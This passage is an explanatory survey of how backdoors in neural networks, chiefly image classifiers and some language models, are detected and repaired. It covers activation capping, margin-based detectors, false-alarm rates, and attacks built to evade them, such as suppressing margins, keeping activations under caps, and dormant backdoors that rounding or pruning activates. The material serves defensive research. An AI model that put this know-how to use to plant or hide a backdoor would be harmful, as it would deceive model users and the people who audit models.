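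To check whether memorization causes false positives, Wang and colleagues ran ConfGuard on 2,000 examples from the training data of backdoored Llama models. The average false positive rate was between 0.6 and 9%, depending on the dataset and target, and reached 32% in one setting. They conclude that memorization doesn't affect the detector. But the model had seen these examples only a few times, so the test is weak evidence about text it has seen thousands of times. They also suspect that Qwen's 18.6% on CommonsenseQA arose because Qwen had already trained on that dataset or something similar, which suggests that memorization does affect the detector.

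BAIT could make the same mistake, because it searches for any sentence that the model continues confidently whatever the prompt. In one attack, the trigger made a translation model refuse to translate, and BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", an ordinary refusal that many benign chat models have learned. The benign model in that comparison scored only 0.57, so stock phrases don't always push a model's score over the threshold. A direct test would be to train benign models with the same harmless sentence in 10% of the training responses and run both detectors on them.

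Even that test couldn't settle every case. A company might train its assistant to answer any question about refunds with one fixed paragraph, which is technically the same as planting a backdoor with "refund" as the trigger. The probabilities could look identical to those of an attack. BAIT at least recovers the text, so a person can judge whether it belongs there.

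## Removing the excess score to repair the model

Wang and colleagues, who built MM-BD, attribute the target class's high margin to overfitting, which makes some neurons respond far more strongly to the trigger than to clean images. Repairing the model by capping unusually large activations can test this explanation. If those activations produce the extra score, the cap should disable the backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean images, which rarely produce activations that large.

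In the road-sign network, capping the third latent feature at 0.5 reduces the sticker's contribution to the "speed limit" logit from 8 to 2. The "speed limit" logit falls to 5 while the "stop" logit stays at 6, so the network recognizes the stop sign again. Clean signs have a value of 0 on this feature, so the cap doesn't affect them.

### Choosing the caps

MM-BM, the repair method that Wang and colleagues published alongside MM-BD, caps each neuron's output. If a neuron's activation is $\sigma$ and its cap is $z$, the next layer receives $\min\{\sigma, z\}$. All positions in a convolutional channel share one cap. The method doesn't change the network's weights.

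The caps should be as low as possible without harming clean accuracy. With $z_l$ for the vector of caps in layer $l$, the problem is

$$\min \sum_l \|z_l\|_2 \quad\text{subject to an accuracy of at least } 95\% \text{ on a small clean set } D.$$

Gradient descent can't work with accuracy directly, because accuracy changes in jumps. MM-BM therefore minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x)-g_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_l\|z_l\|_2,$$

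where $K$ is the number of classes, $g_c$ is the original logit of class $c$ and $\bar g_c$ is the logit with the caps in place. The squared differences keep the logits of clean images near their original values, while the other term pushes the caps down. The caps start high, for example at 100. After each step, MM-BM checks the accuracy on the clean set, then raises $\lambda$ if it is at least 95% and lowers it otherwise.

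Wang and colleagues match the old logits instead of training on the correct labels because training on labels could raise the winning logits further, especially with so few images. For the ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, they capped three convolutional layers and used 20 clean images per class. The repair took about 25 seconds.

The table gives their average results when every class except the target was a source class.

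| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-noise patch | 99.9% | 1.8% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Single-color patch | 98.4% | 5.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Blended patch | 96.9% | 9.9% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| One pixel (additive) | 91.3% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 88.3% |
| Chessboard (additive) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 91.1% | 90.7% |

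Capping disabled most of the backdoors for four of the five triggers, as the explanation predicts. It also worked on several attacks that don't use a fixed patch. Capping reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 9% for WaNet and from 99% to 12% for the input-aware attack.

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the repaired model recognizes the true class, since the model could assign triggered images to some third class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* by retesting MM-BM with 50 clean images per class. The capped networks correctly classified 86.5% of the images with the noise patch, compared with 89.1% of clean images. Most triggered images therefore still contained evidence for the true class, and the caps removed the excess score that had outweighed it.

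An older repair method, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then retrains the rest. With 500 clean images per class, the noise patch still had a success rate of 89.5% after fine-pruning. In the retest, some channels responded strongly to both clean and triggered images, which may explain this result. Fine-pruning keeps such a channel because it is active on clean images, but a cap can remove only the activation above the channel's normal range. This suggests that the size of the activations matters more than whether the backdoor has its own neurons.

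### Why capping fails on the chessboard trigger

Capping barely affected the chessboard trigger. Yet MM-BD detected most of the chessboard models in the same setting, so the target class usually had an unusually large margin. The chessboard raises individual activations only slightly above their levels on clean images, so the caps remove little.

Small increases in many activations can add up to a large change in a logit. Suppose each of 100 neurons ranges from 0 to 2 on clean images, and its weight is 1 higher for the target class than for the source class. A trigger that raises each activation by 0.1 increases the target's logit by 10 relative to the source's, even if every activation stays within its normal range. Capping each activation at 2 would not reduce this increase, and a much lower cap would also remove part of the signal the model uses to classify clean images. Clean images don't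 produce the same effect because their activations don't all rise together.

A large margin can therefore occur without any unusually large activation. Overfitting may still be the cause, but it doesn't always take the form MM-BM was designed to remove.

The result was similar on GTSRB, where capping reduced the chessboard's success rate only from 99.8% to 78.2%. The one-pixel trigger's success rate was still 26.8% after capping, while the blended patch's fell to 1.5%.

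Repairs that change the weights can remove the chessboard backdoor. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then uses the copy to guide the retraining of the original. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 81.1%. Fine-pruning alone reduced the success rate to 52%. Combining it with MM-BM seems to have resulted in 53%, so MM-BM's caps apparently added nothing.

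Capping can also work when the target class's margin looks normal. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models with a penalty on the target class's maximum margin, and MM-BD failed to detect the models with the strongest penalty. MM-BM still reduced these models' average attack success rate to 2.3%. The maximum margin and the size of individual activations are therefore related but separate signs of a backdoor.

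### Limiting the margins directly

MM-BM lowers the caps without checking how much each one contributes to the margins. The retest also introduced MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), which keeps the squared-difference term but replaces the penalty on the caps with a penalty on the margins:

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_c\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{x_{jc}\in\mathcal X}\Big[\bar g_c(x_{jc})-\max_{k\ne c}\bar g_k(x_{jc})\Big].$$

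For each class, MMAC searches for high-margin images from $J$ random starting points, much as MM-BD does. It then adjusts the caps to lower those margins while preserving the logits of clean images. It alternates between these two steps. The method treats every class the same way, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class or even whether the model has a backdoor. The repeated searches make it slower, at about 274 seconds per model.

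The table below gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class. The last column gives the rates when each input is also checked, as described in the next subsection.

| Attack | No repair | MM-BM | MMAC | MMAC with input check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| Random-noise patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
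| WaNet | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Limiting the margins helped most against the chessboard attack, but the result varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. MMAC probably removed the backdoor from some models and left it mostly intact in others. Against most of the other attacks, it did about as well as the simpler method.

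A defender who repairs every model without first testing it for a backdoor also lowers the accuracy of benign models. MMAC reduced their clean accuracy from 91.4% to 87.5%, and MM-BM reduced it to 88.7%.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis offer a mathematical reason for clipping. They argued earlier that a faint trigger works only if the difference between the target and source logits rises steeply in the trigger's direction. A neuron that has reached its cap no longer responds to small increases, so clipping could flatten that slope. But if a clean image's activations are below their caps, clipping doesn't change the slope at that image, and a trigger too faint to push the activations up to the caps has the same effect as before. The argument covers only small additive triggers, which include the chessboard, the trigger that clipping handles worst.

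An attacker who knows about the caps can also try to keep a patch's activations below them. Wang, Xiang and colleagues simulated this by penalizing triggered images during training whenever their activations exceeded the caps. As they increased the penalty, the attack success rate after MMAC rose from 2.5% to 53.1%, but the unrepaired model's clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 77.8%, which could make a buyer suspicious.

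### Is it the same overfitting as in benign models?

If backdoors are a form of overfitting, the same repair might help benign models that overfit for other reasons. Wang, Miller and Kesidis tested this on CIFAR-10 models trained with 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest. Such models favor the common classes. MMAC didn't help, and accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.6%.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis expected this result, because MMAC preserves the logits of clean images. A backdoor barely affects these logits, but class imbalance distorts them, so a repair for imbalance has to change them. The researchers therefore replaced the squared-difference term with ordinary cross-entropy loss on a small balanced set of images, and accuracy rose to 81.0%.

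Most of that gain seems to have come from the balanced images rather than from limiting the margins. In a test of different penalty weights, accuracy was 80.1% with no margin penalty and 80.8% with the best penalty weight. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that high margins cause both problems.

### Comparing the model with its capped copy

Caps can also reveal which inputs carry a trigger. Capping should reduce the margin of a triggered input much more than that of a clean one, so a defender can keep both versions of the network and compare them. For an input $x$ that the original network assigns to class $c^*$, the detection score is

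$$S(x)=\Big[g_{c^*}(x)-\max_{k\neq c^*}g_k(x)\Big]-\Big[\bar g_{c^*}(x)-\max_{k\neq c^*}\bar g_k(x)\Big].$$

In the road-sign network, a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the sticker have similar margins, 6 and 5. Capping the third feature at 0.5 leaves the speed-limit sign's margin at 6, so its score is 0. The stop sign's margin falls to −1, so its score is 6.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues call this method MMDF. It fits a normal distribution to the scores of the clean images and flags an input if a score that high would have a probability below 0.005. The defender can reject a flagged input or use the capped network's prediction, excluding the originally predicted class.

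This check helps when capping weakens a trigger without disabling it. If the margin of an image with the chessboard trigger fell from 12 to 4, the capped network would still predict the target class, but the drop of 8 could be enough to flag the image. In the tests, the check reduced the chessboard trigger's success rate from 26.2% to 0.5%.

Stopping a model from predicting the target class is easier than getting it to predict the correct one. MMDF gave the correct class for only 67% of the chessboard images, compared with 86% of the images with the noise patch. I-BAU, which fine-tunes the weights to resist small perturbations, reached 85% on the chessboard images.

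The scores of clean and triggered images separated clearly for the noise patch and the clean-label attack, which also used a patch, but overlapped for the other attacks.

MMDF also appears to flag more clean images than the 0.5% its threshold was meant to allow. It reduced the accuracy of benign models from 91.4% to 89.0%. When MMDF flags an image, it rules out the original class and predicts another, so every correct prediction it flags becomes an error. If the reported accuracy uses these replacement predictions, MMDF must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times the intended rate.

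### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu et al., CVPR 2026) presents LMR, a method that identifies one suspected target class and retrains the network to give that class lower logits. Clipping, by contrast, does not change the weights and treats all classes alike. LMR has three stages.

It begins by making the model forget its normal task. LMR trains the network to *increase* its cross-entropy loss on a small batch of clean images until its accuracy is near chance. Yang and colleagues argue that this weakens the neurons that clean images use but mostly spares those that serve the backdoor, so the remaining predictions lean toward the target class. With $\theta'$ for the weights after unlearning and $m$ clean images, each class gets the score

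$$s(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_{\theta'}(c\mid x_i),$$

and the class with the highest score is the suspected target. Yang and colleagues report that this found the right class every time, across several architectures and datasets. Some class always has the highest score, however, so the procedure would also name a target in a benign model. It needs a separate detector to establish that there is a backdoor.

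LMR then returns to the original weights and retrains them on clean images. For every image from another class, it requires the logit of the suspected target $t$ to be at least 3 below the strongest competitor. The penalty for falling short is

$$\max\Big(0,\; z_t-\max_{j\neq t}z_j+3\Big).$$

If "speed limit" has a logit of 4.5 on a clean stop sign and "stop" has 6, the penalty is 1.5. LMR also applies cross-entropy loss to images from every class except the target class, which it leaves out temporarily because training on those images could strengthen the backdoor again. It adds a smaller penalty on any image whose true class leads by less than 0.5.

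The last stage restores accuracy on the target class. LMR finds the latent features whose weights for that class changed most during retraining, removes these features from the head, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean images from all classes. Removing the features is meant to keep the fine-tuning from reviving the backdoor.

### What LMR removes and what it costs

Yang and colleagues tested LMR on nine ordinary attacks and three conditional ones. A conditional backdoor stays dormant until someone compresses the model, so inspecting the original model can miss it. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, activated two of these backdoors, and pruning, which removed half of the weights, activated the third. Yang and colleagues applied LMR before compression and measured the result afterward.

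| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary attacks, CIFAR-10 (average) | 96.80% | 0.53% | 95.55% | 95.03% |
| Seven ordinary attacks, ImageNet (average) | 94.18% | 0.68% | 82.50% | 82.26% |
| Quantization | 99.73% | 0.47% | 91.62% | 91.15% |
| Quantization, trained with a clean teacher model | 99.58% | 0.14% | 93.74% | 91.86% |
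| Pruning | 99.99% | 1.54% | 81.74% | 84.08% |

On CIFAR-10, LMR lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on average, but the change varied by attack. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points for Trojan, one of the nine ordinary attacks, and rose by 2.4 for WaNet. Average accuracy across the three conditional attacks didn't change, because the gain on the pruned model offset the losses on the quantized ones. EFRAP, a defense designed for quantization, performed about as well as LMR against the two quantization backdoors and preserved more accuracy, but it did nothing against the pruning attack.

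The required margin of 3 can't by itself explain these results. In the road-sign network, "speed limit" already trails "stop" by 3 on the clean stop sign, so the penalty is 0, but the sticker still adds 8 to "speed limit", easily enough to overtake "stop". For LMR to work, retraining must also reduce the trigger's own effect on the logits.

Plots of the logits during one repair suggest that the repair removed the excess score. In the original model, triggered images had far higher target logits than clean ones. After the repair, the two distributions were close, and the model misclassified 387 triggered images and 386 clean ones. Most of the change came before LMR removed any features from the head.

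This probably depends on the backdoor sharing features with clean images. In the road-sign network, the sticker's feature is 0 on every clean sign, so retraining the head on clean signs would never change that feature's weights. LMR selects features for removal by how their weights have changed, so it would never remove this one. A cap, by contrast, works best on such a feature. LMR's success therefore suggests that in real networks, clean images also partly activate the backdoor's features, or that retraining changes the backbone enough to weaken the trigger.

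A further experiment varied the required margin, using a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and a learning rate so low that ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 92.7%. Without the smaller penalty, required margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 reduced the rate to 69.6%, 42.8%, 36.0% and 4.8% respectively. This is good evidence that pushing down the target logit weakens the backdoor. However, the smaller penalty, which doesn't single out the target class, reduced the rate to 9.8% without any required margin. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model more certain of the true class in general.

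Yang and colleagues compared LMR with eight other defenses, but not with MM-BM or MMAC, and they didn't test it on the chessboard trigger. LMR reduced the success rate of SIG, an attack that spreads a striped pattern over the whole image, from 99.7% to 0.2%. That suggests LMR can handle some triggers that cover the whole image, but the chessboard trigger may affect the network's activations differently than SIG does.

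## False alarms and missed backdoors

The detectors in the previous sections mostly look for a class that the model favors more than it should. They can flag a benign model that has such a class and miss a backdoored model that doesn't.

### Unequal class sizes

The most ordinary innocent reason is a training set with more images of one class than of the others. Suppose it contains $n_a$ images of class $a$ and $n_b$ of class $b$. If the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies in that set, Bayes' rule gives the difference between the two logits for an image $x$:

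$$z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}+\ln\frac{n_a}{n_b}.$$

The last term depends only on the class sizes. Having ten times as many images of class $a$ as of class $b$ raises $a$'s lead over $b$ by 2.3 on every input, and having a hundred times as many raises it by 4.6. In the three-class head used to explain random probes, a bias of 2 sent 79% of the probes to "speed limit". A training set with 7.4 times as many speed-limit signs as signs of each other kind could produce that bias without any attack.

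Wang and colleagues tested how much class imbalance MM-BD tolerates. They trained benign models on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the truck class, using both ordinary sampling and reweighted sampling, which draws images from small classes more often. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but flagged benign models when the imbalance was severe. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so even in the severe cases the truck class was at most five times the size of each other class, and many real datasets are more uneven.

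Poisoning also makes the classes unequal in size, so a detector might be finding the largest class rather than the backdoor. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, points out that at a poisoning rate of 20%, the target class holds about 28% of the training data. In a ten-class dataset, the target class has the poisoned 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%. Every other class has 8%, so anyone with the training set could find the target by counting labels.

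MM-BD has no access to the labels, and two results suggest that it detects more than class size. It flagged the model trained on the class-balanced poisoned set described earlier, with a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-7}$. In *LoRA as Oracle*, MM-BD ranked the true target first in 80.0% of the backdoored models at the 20% poisoning rate, but in only 0 to 50% of those trained on GTSRB, depending on the network. GTSRB has 43 classes, so that much poisoning makes the target about 12 times as large as the average class. If class size alone produced the signal, MM-BD should have done best on GTSRB.

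Class imbalance can also hide a backdoor. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting poisoned samples, tests a BadNets attack on handwritten digits with the largest class up to 200 times the size of the smallest. It concludes that detectors miss triggers because imbalance makes their statistics biased and unstable, as large classes dominate the estimates and small ones provide only noisy signals. In MM-BD, a large benign class with a high margin could similarly stretch the null distribution and make the target class look less unusual.

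A defender who knows the class sizes can correct for them, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues do in DistScan. HTell works without the class sizes, but it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of benign GTSRB models. Its thresholds came from other benign GTSRB models, so they already reflected that dataset's usual class imbalance.

### A benign model with one very large margin

Wang and colleagues also produced a false alarm on purpose. They trained a benign CIFAR-10 model with an extra loss term that rewarded a large maximum margin for the truck class. Its accuracy was 91.42%, about the same as that of ordinary benign models, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of $1.2\times10^{-11}$, lower than the p-value for the backdoored model with balanced classes.

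The p-value measures how far the largest margin lies from the others. It isn't the probability that the model is benign, and even an extreme value can't prove that anyone poisoned the training data.

Wang and colleagues note that an honest developer would have no reason to use this loss. A more realistic concern is that ordinary data could produce the same effect in a benign model.

### Triggers that nobody planted

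Suppose all the speed-limit photographs in a road-sign dataset came from one camera, which printed the date in the corner. A network trained on them could learn to associate the date with "speed limit". It could end up with exactly the same weights as the backdoored road-sign network would have if its trigger were the date instead of the sticker, so inspecting the weights could not reveal whether someone had planted the pattern.

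Real datasets contain natural features that act like backdoor triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes how a small change to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", even though nobody has altered the training set. It also cites earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to images of other classes made models more likely to predict "deer". The paper argues that without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. An attacker can also use a rare natural feature as the trigger.

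Natural triggers can be as compact as planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched models trained without poisoning for the kinds of triggers attackers use. It found natural counterparts for most of the planted attacks it examined, including patches, triggers that differ between images, and triggers for text models. In one example, the natural patch changed an area of about 22 by 22 pixels, a fifth of the planted patch's area.

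Natural backdoors in benign models can cause many false alarms. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), a method for telling natural triggers from planted ones, up to 40% of the 552 benign models in the second round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS assume that planted triggers are small, so they can flag benign models that have small natural triggers and miss planted triggers that are large.

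The 40% doesn't directly measure how often score-based detectors would fail. A natural trigger changes a prediction even if it puts its class ahead by only 0.1, but MM-BD flags a model only if one class's maximum margin is far above the others. Only the strongest natural triggers should therefore cause false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still presents it as a hypothesis that a detector's false positive rate may rise with the number of natural vulnerabilities in benign models. One could test this by measuring the strongest natural trigger in each benign model and checking whether the flagged models have stronger ones.

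Whether an alarm caused by a natural trigger is a mistake depends on why the defender is looking. The alarm is useful to someone who wants to know if a sticker could fool the model, but it would mislead someone who wants to know if the supplier is dishonest. *EX-RAY* also makes this distinction, arguing that users can keep a model with natural triggers if they take precautions, and that the model's creators don't deserve blame for weaknesses they could hardly avoid.

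### Thresholds depend on the training recipe

Even without an unusual class, two benign models can receive different scores because their developers trained them differently. Suppose a head has two classes, and one class's logit is 0.5 higher than the other's on every probe. That class's average probability is 0.62. If longer training doubled all the logits, the difference would be 1 and the average probability 0.73. A detector that flags averages above 0.7 would flag only the model trained for longer, although both models make the same predictions.

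MM-BD's p-value avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the logit scale, but it can't correct for a training recipe that affects some classes more than others. HTell's thresholds depend on the scale, so they are reliable only for models trained much like its reference models. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that detection across many combinations of architecture and dataset remains difficult.

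The detector BARBIE, which compares a suspect model with benign reference models, wrongly flagged 59% of the benign models in the HTell benchmark. Yu and colleagues suspect that this happened because the benign models were trained from scratch with different random seeds, so they differed from one another more than BARBIE allows for.

A small experiment on language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows the effect of the recipe more directly. The detector scores each token by how strongly the weight change from fine-tuning acts on it, then compares that score with the token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned reference models. When the reference models used a different recipe from the suspects, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean suspects. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight change to the typical size for the reference models, the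 detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model.

Six models are too few to give a reliable rate, but the false alarms occur because larger weight changes raise the scores of ordinary tokens. If a token's score averages 10 in the reference models with a standard deviation of 2, a recipe that doubles every weight change would raise an ordinary token's score from 10 to 20, five standard deviations above the average, with no backdoor present. Rescaling fixes this only if the recipe changes all the weights in about the same proportion.

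*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) proposes a threshold meant to work for every model, which would remove the need to match recipes. Its statistic, expected transferability (ET), estimates how often a small change that makes the model misclassify one image does the same to another image of the same class. A trigger should work on both, while a change tailored to one image often won't. The method uses a threshold of ½ for every dataset and network, and the paper reports that this caught most attacks with very few false detections. The method needs 20 clean images per class, and it must assume a formula for the trigger in order to reconstruct it. The paper suggests running two versions in parallel, one for additive triggers and one for patches.

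### How many alarms would be real?

A false positive rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to every benign model, and in most collections benign models are probably the large majority. If a share $q$ of the models is backdoored and the detector has a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

$$\frac{qT}{qT+(1-q)F}.$$

Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, of which 100 (1%) are backdoored and 9,900 are benign. The table applies three pairs of measured rates to these models, from HTell's main test, the MM-BD threshold test by Wang and colleagues, and the MM-BD retest by Yu and colleagues.

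| Detector | True / false positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Benign models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.03% / 2.11% | 99 | 209 | 32% |
| MM-BD, original test | 91.3% / 11.3% | 91 | 1,119 | 7.5% |
| MM-BD, retest | 35.1% / 19.4% | 35 | 1,921 | 1.8% |

HTell would flag 308 models, about two-thirds of them benign. With MM-BD's original rates, 1,119 of 1,210 flagged models would be benign. In HTell's main test, 99.8% of the flagged models were backdoored, but only because that test contained 4,850 backdoored models and 426 benign ones.

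A flag can still be a useful reason to inspect a model more closely. HTell would reduce the number of models to inspect from 10,000 to 308 and miss one backdoored model. About one in 10,000 of the unflagged models would be backdoored, compared with one in 100 of all the models. But a site that deleted every flagged model would delete about two benign models for each backdoored one.

The 1% share of backdoored models is an assumption. If 10% of the models were backdoored, 84% of HTell's flags would be correct. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because nine false alarms among 426 benign models are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 4%. If 1% of the models were backdoored, half of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 1%, and a fifth at 4%.

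Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but researchers need many benign models to measure by how much. In the threshold test by Wang and colleagues, MM-BD had no false positives at a threshold of 0.005. If that test used about 30 benign models, as their main experiment did, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, which would mean about 940 false alarms on the hypothetical site. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, HTell's false positive rate would have to be about 0.11%. Researchers would need to test about 2,700 benign models to establish a rate that low, even if the test produced no false alarms.

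Another option is to run a second detector on the flagged models. If HTell and MM-BD made independent errors at the rates their inventors reported, about 90 backdoored and 24 benign models would fail both tests, and 79% of the remaining flags would be correct. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a benign class that is much larger than the others or has a strong natural trigger could stand out in both tests.

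### Weak attacks and low poisoning rates

Detectors also miss backdoors. When a clean-label attack succeeded only 11% of the time, MM-BD detected one of ten backdoored models. That detection may be due to chance, since MM-BD also flags about one in ten benign models on the same dataset.

This backdoor is weak, but capping the activations of these models reduced its success rate from 11% to 1.7%, so most of the 11% seems to have been a real effect of the trigger. An attacker who can try repeatedly may also accept a low rate. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be about 70%. But the trigger may only ever work on the same few images, which would make repetition less useful.

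The misses at a higher poisoning rate are more worrying, because the attack succeeded 65% of the time and MM-BD still missed four of ten models. Wang and colleagues claim only that the maximum margin reveals attacks with a sufficiently high success rate. Many test collections leave out weaker attacks. The DistScan experiments, for instance, kept a backdoored model only if its average precision was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. The published detection rates are therefore little evidence of how well these methods detect backdoors that work half the time.

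A low poisoning rate can make even an effective backdoor harder to find. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* attributes the unusually low detection rates it reports to its low poisoning rate, and notes that the papers introducing the older detectors used much higher ones. In an additional CIFAR-10 test, Yang, Miller and Kesidis raised the rate to 10%. Their modified version of MM-BD suppresses each class's natural features. The table shows how many models the original and modified versions caught.

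| Attack | MM-BD | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet (warping) | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 88% | 96% |
| Clean-label | 78% | 100% |
| Bpp (reduces the number of colors) | 66% | 88% |

At lower poisoning rates, the modified version detected fewer of the models with input-aware and clean-label backdoors. Detection rates from papers that poison a tenth of the data may therefore overstate how often backdoors would be detected when attackers poison much less.

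Detection doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned images. Wang and colleagues also tested a label-smoothed attack, which uses several triggers and gives poisoned images the target label only with some probability. Each trigger alone has a limited effect, but together they cause a confident misclassification. With about 80 poisoned images (0.16% of the training set), the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time, and MM-BD detected it. They trained only one model at that rate, so the result doesn't show how often MM-BD would detect such an attack.

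*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) treats the poisoning rate as one part of "training intensity", along with the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It finds that intensity strongly affects how hard a backdoor is to detect. Researchers usually pick settings that make the backdoor effective and the training quick, whereas a real attacker may care more about staying hidden. The paper therefore proposes testing detectors on models trained at unusually low and high intensities.

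For image classifiers, margins may explain why two backdoors with the same success rate can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. The success rate doesn't measure the margin, which is how far the target class leads the other classes. Reporting the margins of triggered inputs along with the success rate would make the difference between such backdoors visible.

### Several targets, or all of them

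MM-BD compares the largest maximum margin with the rest, so an attack with several target classes distorts the comparison by including other targets' large margins in the rest. Suppose a ten-class model has maximum margins between 9 and 11 for non-target classes, 32 for one target class, and 30 for any other target classes. The p-values below come from a Gamma distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to all the margins except the largest.

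| Number of target classes | Margins used for the null distribution | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine between 9 and 11 | Almost 0 | Backdoored |
| 2 | Eight between 9 and 11, one of 30 | 0.01 | Backdoored |
| 3 | Seven between 9 and 11, two of 30 | 0.18 | Benign |

With three targets, the fitted curve is so wide that a margin of 32 looks ordinary. The target classes' margins are still three times as large as those of the other classes, and a person would notice the gap at once. *RPP* leaves out backdoors with several triggers or targets because they are difficult to detect even with methods that offer no guarantees.

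In an all-to-all attack, no ordinary classes remain for the null distribution, so a defender needs an outside standard. The 2022 method judges each class separately against a fixed threshold of ½, so it needs no benign models and should also work when there are only two classes. HTell's alternative version, which uses benign models, handles both clean-label and all-to-all attacks. In a clean-label test, it caught 86 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of 30 benign ones. At that 10% false positive rate, only 9% of the flags on the hypothetical site would be correct if 1% of its models carried a clean-label backdoor.

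A defender can also repair a model without deciding whether it has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues capped the activations of ten all-to-all models, which reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7%, with an average accuracy of 89.3%. The repair doesn't compare classes, so the number of targets made no difference.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until compression

Developers often compress a network before putting it on a phone or in a car, and this step can activate the conditional backdoors described in the previous section. Yang and colleagues define the quantized case with four conditions. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and its triggered version $\tau(x)$, the original network $f$ and the quantized network $f_Q$ satisfy

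$$f(x)=f(\tau(x))=y,\qquad f_Q(x)=y,\qquad f_Q(\tau(x))=t,$$

where $t$ is the target class. The definition for pruning is the same, with the pruned network in place of $f_Q$.

Rounding errors can produce this behavior. For example, the benign road-sign network could have 20 additional latent features, each equal to 1 when the sticker is present and 0 otherwise. Ten of them have a weight of 0.51 on the speed-limit logit, and the other ten have a weight of −0.49. Before quantization, the sticker adds only 0.2 to that logit, so a stop sign with the sticker has logits of 6 for "stop" and 3.2 for "speed limit". If quantization rounds every weight to a whole number, 0.51 becomes 1 and −0.49 becomes 0. The sticker then adds 10, so the logit for "speed limit" rises to 13 while the logit for "stop" stays at 6, and the network misclassifies the sign. Clean signs get the same logits before and after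 quantization. Real quantization uses much finer steps, so a real attack has to combine many smaller errors.

The same example shows why score-based detectors could miss the backdoor. If the 20 features always rise and fall together, they add at most 0.2 to any margin in the original network. Random probes would do no better. They would raise the speed-limit logit by only 0.1 on average, because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel. After rounding, the average rise would be 5.

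Yang and colleagues write that most methods can't detect these backdoors before compression, but their experiments test repairs, not detectors. Their own repair has to identify the target class before compression, so the original weights probably contain some trace of the target.

The obvious precaution is to test the compressed network, since that is the one in use, and detectors can do this in principle. Yu and colleagues ran HTell on networks with 8-bit weights and caught 39 of 40 backdoored models without a false alarm, but an attacker had planted those backdoors by flipping bits, and none was dormant. Testing the compressed network is harder for a website that hosts models, because it doesn't know how each user will compress them. The pruning attack that Yang and colleagues used was designed to work whenever a user removed between 30% and 90% of the weights, so one test within that range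 might be enough for that attack, but a different kind of compression would need its own test.

### Limits set by attackers and by theory

An attacker who controls training can suppress the high margin that MM-BD uses to detect backdoors, but Wang and colleagues found that this somewhat reduces accuracy or attack success and takes a lot of computing time. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MM-BD detected 5 of 88 models backdoored with patch attacks designed to evade detection, while HTell detected 87.

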